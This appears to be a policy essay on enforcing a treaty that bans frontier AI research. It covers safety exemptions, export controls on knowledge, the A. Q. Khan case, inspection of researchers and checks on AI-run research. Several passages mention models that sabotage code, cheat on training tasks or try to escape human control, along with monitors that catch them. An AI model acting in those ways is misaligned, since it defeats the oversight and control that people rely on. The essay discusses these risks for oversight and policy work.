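*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025), recommends judging each area separately by how far cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. It finds that shared protocols and methods for verifying what AI developers are doing may be suitable for rivals to work on together.

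Verification tools look like the easiest case. A device that proves how a computing cluster was used doesn't improve the models trained on it, and a non-party that installs one becomes easier to trust. Methods for monitoring a finished model, such as those that catch it sabotaging code, mostly limit harm, though they might lead a developer to deploy a model it would otherwise have withheld.

Security help is harder to exempt. Helping a foreign laboratory protect its model weights benefits everyone by keeping them from criminals and terrorists, but the same defences could keep out intelligence agencies looking for forbidden training runs. A member state might reasonably help protect existing models but refuse to secure the network of a project it wants to stop. Alignment training is the hardest to exempt, because it changes the model itself and often makes it more useful.

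The MIRI draft only partly settles whether safety help is allowed. Its four categories of Restricted Research don't name safety work, so an alignment method is allowed if it neither significantly increases capabilities towards superintelligence nor dramatically cuts the compute required. A method like reinforcement learning from human feedback might well have been restricted under this test, and its inventors could hardly have known beforehand. The draft is stricter about help to a Banned project. On the plain wording of Article VIII, an engineer who makes a forbidden training run safer is assisting it, whatever her motive.

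Under a treaty that uses only general verbs, whether her help was prohibited would depend on whether it advanced the forbidden work. Giving the developer a tool that monitors the finished model probably wouldn't be a violation, but spending two weeks fixing the model's tendency to cheat on its training tasks probably would be, because the training run might have failed without her.

A workable exemption would combine a short list with a test. The list could cover verification tools, methods for monitoring finished models and protection for existing weights. The treaty's technical body could add an alignment method if tests show that it doesn't let a model reach the same general performance with noticeably less compute. Testing takes time, so warnings should be exempt without it. If a researcher discovers that a certain kind of training makes models try to escape human control, a foreign developer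 about to use it needs to know that day. The warning may spare the developer a failed run, but withholding it would work against the treaty's purpose of preventing a catastrophe.

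## Detecting and policing transfers of knowledge

A ban on assisting foreign AI research and any exemption for safety warnings both work only if somebody can find out who told what to whom. Customs officers can't, because knowledge travels by email and conversation. Signals-intelligence agencies could intercept some of the messages, but Stewart points out that they don't usually check whether companies follow export law.

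Even an agency that read every message would have trouble picking out the illegal ones. Bromley, Brockmann and Maletta write in *Controls on intangible transfers of technology and additive manufacturing* that a company in a controlled industry may send controlled data many times a day, to its own branches and to others in its supply chain. Most of these transfers are lawful. Governments therefore require the people who hold the knowledge to keep track of it, and later check that they have done so.

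### Records, audits and outreach

France and the United States used to approve sensitive exports in advance, but they now leave much of the work to exporters and check it later, according to Idiart's *The Role of Intangible Transfer of Technology*. Idiart, who advises Airbus on export rules, writes that French exporters classify their own technology. With some exceptions, they must apply for a licence for technical data on a controlled product once the product reaches level five on a nine-level readiness scale, roughly when its parts work in laboratory tests. This suits aircraft, which take years to move through the levels. An AI team can test a new idea on a small model within a week, so it would have to reclassify its work constantly.

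The basic international advice is in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006). The member states agreed to support:

- laws that define what an intangible export is and when it happens;
- handbooks, seminars and outreach to the companies, universities and individuals that hold controlled technology;
- compliance programmes inside those organisations, run by export control officers;
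- records of what an exporter transferred, when and to whom, which officials can inspect;
- regular compliance checks, training for investigators, surveillance of suspects, and penalties.

The duty to keep records covers only transfers "for which licenses have been issued", which leaves a large gap. The records show whether a licensed exporter stayed within its licence, but they seldom expose an exporter who never applied for one. Most general AI training methods need no licence, so under this advice nobody would have to record their transfer.

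An exporter can also falsify its records. Bromley and Maletta report that Dutch customs officials had this concern about cloud storage. The officials could require strong security for controlled data, but they didn't know how to check that a company provided it or how to detect made-up logs.

Once investigators have a suspect, they can go through emails, business documents and payments, and experts who travel abroad to help often carry notes or files with them. Getting the first tip is harder. Outreach can help, since a professor who knows the rules is more likely to notice when a visitor asks for something odd. But Bromley and Maletta found that some universities responded poorly, and that officials often lost their contacts when university managers changed jobs. Hobbyist biologists were also hard to engage, and independent AI researchers would probably be no easier.

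Stewart suggests paying less attention to the moment of export. Every company that handles payment cards must follow a common security standard, which includes firewalls, encryption and logs of who opened what. He thinks governments could require something similar of any firm that holds controlled technology, whether or not it exports. This would protect against theft as well as careless emails. It would also suit an AI treaty like the MIRI draft better than a rule that applies only to exports, because the draft forbids sharing Banned Research at home as well as abroad.

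### A. Q. Khan at Almelo

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO was a contractor for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to separate its isotopes. Khan was cleared only for less sensitive work, but FDO needed someone who could read technical German. In late 1974 it sent him to Urenco's site at Almelo for 16 days to help translate centrifuge designs.

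People noticed Khan taking notes in a foreign script, and he said he was writing letters home. Frits Veerman, a photographer who shared an office with him, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's house and warned their employer, which did not welcome the warning. In October 1975, after Khan had asked suspicious questions at a trade fair, the firm moved him away from centrifuge work. In December he went to Pakistan on holiday and did not return to his job. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could watch what he did next.

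Bromley and Maletta describe how Khan started Pakistan's enrichment programme by combining Urenco blueprints with his own experience and his contacts among clandestine suppliers. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for letters asking former colleagues for secret information. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because the authorities had not properly served the summons.

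By then no court could undo the harm. Khan's network went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's first production centrifuge derives from a design he took in the 1970s, and Iran was still running thousands of these machines half a century later. Libya bought many parts but never got an enrichment plant working. This fits Michael Aaron Dennis's view, cited by Bromley and Maletta, that a lack of tacit knowledge may have held back some of Khan's customers.

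The main failure was over access, because the limit on what Khan could see was not enforced when FDO needed a translator. AI companies have many people in similar positions, such as contractors who repair computing clusters and can read the code running on them. France has dealt with this risk through a 2011 decree that requires security clearance for anyone, whatever their nationality, who wants to work in certain restricted research areas.

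The warning signs look clearer in hindsight. Plenty of honest engineers take notes in their own language, and most people who ask a lot of questions at a trade fair are just curious. Veerman's report was better evidence because he had seen particular documents where they should not have been. An agency that acts on habits or passports will mostly bother innocent people. It has a better chance of catching the next Khan if it protects colleagues who make specific reports. Veerman had no such protection and later lost his job.

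A stolen AI method would normally lose its value much faster than a centrifuge design did, because continuing research would make it obsolete. Under a treaty that stopped research, a method stolen in the first year might still be close to the best available in the tenth.

### Different rules for the same file

Suppose a German, a British and a Dutch laboratory each store an unpublished, export-controlled training recipe on a secure server in Virginia, and nobody outside the laboratories' own countries opens it. Under the national rules that Bromley and Maletta compared in 2018, the German laboratory would have needed a licence, but the other two generally would not.

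Germany treated moving a file to a server outside the EU as an export. Britain, then still an EU member, went by the location of the person opening the file. The Netherlands did the same if the server was secure, and it expected at least end-to-end encryption. British officials also favoured good security, but did not accept encryption as a substitute for following the export rules. EU members also disagreed about email. Some thought an employee who opened a controlled attachment on a business trip had exported it, while others objected only if the employee showed it to someone abroad.

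Companies can take advantage of differences in how countries license exports. Germany reportedly required the company Gamma to get a separate licence for each export of intrusion software, and Gamma later reportedly moved that work to countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Italy reportedly let Gamma's competitor Hacking Team export for years under a general licence. Bromley and Maletta caution that governments publish too little about their licences to show how much the rules influenced such decisions.

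Governments know about these problems. In December 2025 Malaysia's export controller called intangible transfers complex and under-regulated, according to The Sun's *Miti to tighten oversight of intangible technology transfers* (2025). Mondaq's *Export compliance for Canadian aerospace and defence* reports that Canada has published guidance with particular emphasis on exporting technical data through cloud services. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts* (2026) announced a general evaluation of the EU's dual-use regulation to find its shortcomings. If each party to an AI treaty wrote its own rules on what counts as sharing, the result would probably be the same patchwork of national rules.

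Prosecutions for passing on knowledge seem to be rare. Prosecutors may have to prove what someone said in a private conversation and that a control list covered it. Stewart says that governments tend not to use their technical-assistance controls often, though he considers them a helpful deterrent. He cites the conviction of the Tennessee professor J. Reece Roth, and so do Bromley and Maletta, which suggests that there are few cases to choose from.

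Other laws can be easier to use than export controls. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers into a notes program, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. He was also setting up an AI company in China, and while he was there a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors did not have to show that the files were on an export-control list. But trade-secret law depends on an owner who wants to keep the secret, and a company that deliberately sells its methods to a forbidden project has no reason to report the sale.

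### Consensus with Russia at the table

Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, both of which decide by consensus. According to Hogan Lovells, Russia has been vetoing new Wassenaar entries since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Wassenaar members still agree on less contentious changes. In December 2025 they revised entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, and stopped controlling certain temperature sensors.

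Members can still agree on advice. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Good Practices* include a paper on controlling intangible transfers, which its governments endorsed in Cape Town in July 2025. The paper may help licensing officers, but it is not binding and adds nothing to a control list.

In 2024 American and European officials discussed excluding Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one". Russia was still a member at the end of 2025. Governments have mostly bypassed its veto instead. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that states increasingly act alone or through other frameworks, though none has made a serious effort to dismantle the existing export control groups.

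France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists of emerging technologies. Hogan Lovells warns that these lists may differ in wording and coverage. The EU then added blocked items to its common list. It added certain chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

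Working around a veto is reasonable for chipmaking machines, because a few allied countries make most of them and can refuse to sell, but it would work badly for a ban on research. If the United States or China used its veto under the MIRI draft to block a ban on a new training method, the other could ban the method at home, but research on it could continue in the country that cast the veto.

### Checking on researchers

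*Article IX* of the treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers how compliance with the research ban would be checked. Each party would have a national agency get to know researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them what is Restricted and punish violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for people who make a Restricted discovery by accident, which partly makes up for Article VIII's lack of an exemption for warnings.

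The treaty's own inspectors could then interview people who used to do Restricted Research or now work in neighbouring fields, monitor their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The later draft by Scher and colleagues also relies on interviews and whistleblowers.

Whether this is practical depends on how many people inspectors have to follow. Besides the about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, Scher and colleagues count about 70,000 people who attend AI conferences. A note to *Article IX*, however, cites David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon at the time, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model.

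Interviewing the 5,000 looks manageable. If everyone has one interview a year, and each takes two inspectors two days including preparation, that comes to 20,000 inspector-days a year, or about 100 full-time inspectors. Interviewing 70,000 people would need about 1,400. Conference attendance is a rough guide, since some people attend several conferences, many work on harmless applications, and some of the most important researchers attend none.

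Interpreting the answers is harder. Suppose that 20 of the 5,000 people interviewed are helping a secret project, and that interviewers correctly suspect half of them but also wrongly suspect 5 percent of everyone else. They would then suspect 10 guilty people and about 250 innocent ones. If the 20 were among 70,000 people instead, the interviewers would suspect about 3,500 innocent people. Interviews are therefore of limited use without other evidence to check the answers against.

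Iraq in the 1990s is a useful precedent. Rihab Taha, the "Dr Germ" of Stewart's case study, told UN inspectors that a plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors doubted this partly because supplier records showed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. In AI, the equivalent of the supplier records would be code, computing bills and payroll data.

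By monitoring employment, inspectors can detect a secret project when the specialists who join it drop out of sight. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western nuclear scientists had stopped publishing, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue in AI, because company researchers already publish little, but inspectors might well notice if thirty specialists in large training runs left their jobs within a few months and named no new employer.

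Tracking thousands of people who may have done nothing wrong is a serious intrusion, and an authoritarian government could use the system against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they expect less than on the present course. *Article IX* also cites a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. A researcher with a secure job on permitted work has less reason to sell knowledge and is easier to find.

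Embedded auditors are the most promising of the three methods because they can compare what a team says with its code and logs. But they would be in much the same position as Khan at Almelo. An auditor who spends a year inside a laboratory learns which methods work, and may then take that knowledge home to a country that wants it. The treaty could reduce this risk by letting auditors read sensitive files only on the laboratory's own machines and by making them wait before taking jobs in AI.

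### Which transfers inspectors would catch

Publishing is the easiest of the four activities to detect, since a paper has to be public to reach its readers. The national agency could read what appears online, but it would find out too late to stop the method from spreading and might never identify an author who posted anonymously.

Formal teaching and employment also leave traces, such as enrolment records, visas and salaries. Monitoring could show that an engineer has moved to a laboratory outside the treaty, or that a professor has taken on a student whose employer runs such a laboratory, but it wouldn't show what they discuss. An embedded auditor might find out, but few laboratories have one.

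Consulting is much harder to detect because an engineer can spend two weeks abroad repairing a failed training run without changing her job or address. If she works by video call, she doesn't need to travel. Her fee might appear in bank records, unless the client pays her through a front company or in shares. The best evidence is in the client's logs and messages, but a client outside the treaty won't let auditors in. Inspectors would depend on intelligence agencies, a colleague's disclosure, or the consultant inadvertently revealing the work in an interview.

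*Article IX* adds little for rented compute, which other parts of the treaty cover by monitoring chips. Detection would rely mainly on providers' duties to identify customers and count chip-hours. Interviewing a data-centre manager could still help if a customer's computing use didn't match its stated purpose.

| Activity | Best evidence | What *Article IX* adds | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | The paper itself | An agency that tells authors what is Restricted | Anonymous authors, and detection after release |
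| Teaching and employing | Enrolment, visa and job records | Monitoring of jobs, and auditors in some laboratories | What people say to each other |
| Consulting | The client's logs and payments | Interviews | Remote help to clients outside the treaty |
| Renting compute | Bills and chip monitoring | Interviews as a cross-check | Resellers and false customer names |

For the last three, the recipient often holds the best evidence, but the recipients that matter most are likely to be outside the treaty, so inspectors would mainly see evidence from the helper's side. They would probably learn of a large transfer involving many people but miss one expert's advice to a foreign friend.

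### When AI systems do the research

*Article IX* concentrates on people, and will work less well as AI systems take over more of the research. Whistleblowing is the clearest example. Suppose each member of a secret project independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If the project has 50 people, the chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is 64 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and only five people remain, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The real figures are unknown. A small team can also choose its members for loyalty, which would lower the chance further.

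Lists of experts would also become less useful. A competent programmer who has never worked at a frontier laboratory, and whom no inspector is watching, might be able to direct a strong research model. Interviewing that programmer might reveal little about the method, because the model devised it and the programmer may not fully understand it. Scher and colleagues warn in general terms that advances in AI could make the agreement they propose less effective.

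Research models would be easier to inspect than human researchers in one respect. Human researchers discuss ideas in corridors and forget why they made a choice, but a company can configure a model to log every experiment it proposes and every file it opens. Auditors could use other models to search these logs for Banned methods. This works only if the logs are complete and genuine, and the Dutch customs officials had the same worry. Auditors would therefore have to compare the logs with an independent record of how long the chips ran.

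A model that does AI research needs chips, which are easier for inspectors to find than a conversation. Inspectors could require large providers to record which customers use models heavily for AI research, and check those customers first. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on 16 undeclared H100s would escape both this check and the interviews. If models that can run on so few chips become good researchers, the treaty's parties would have to lower the number of chips that people may keep undeclared, or accept that some Banned Research will go undetected.
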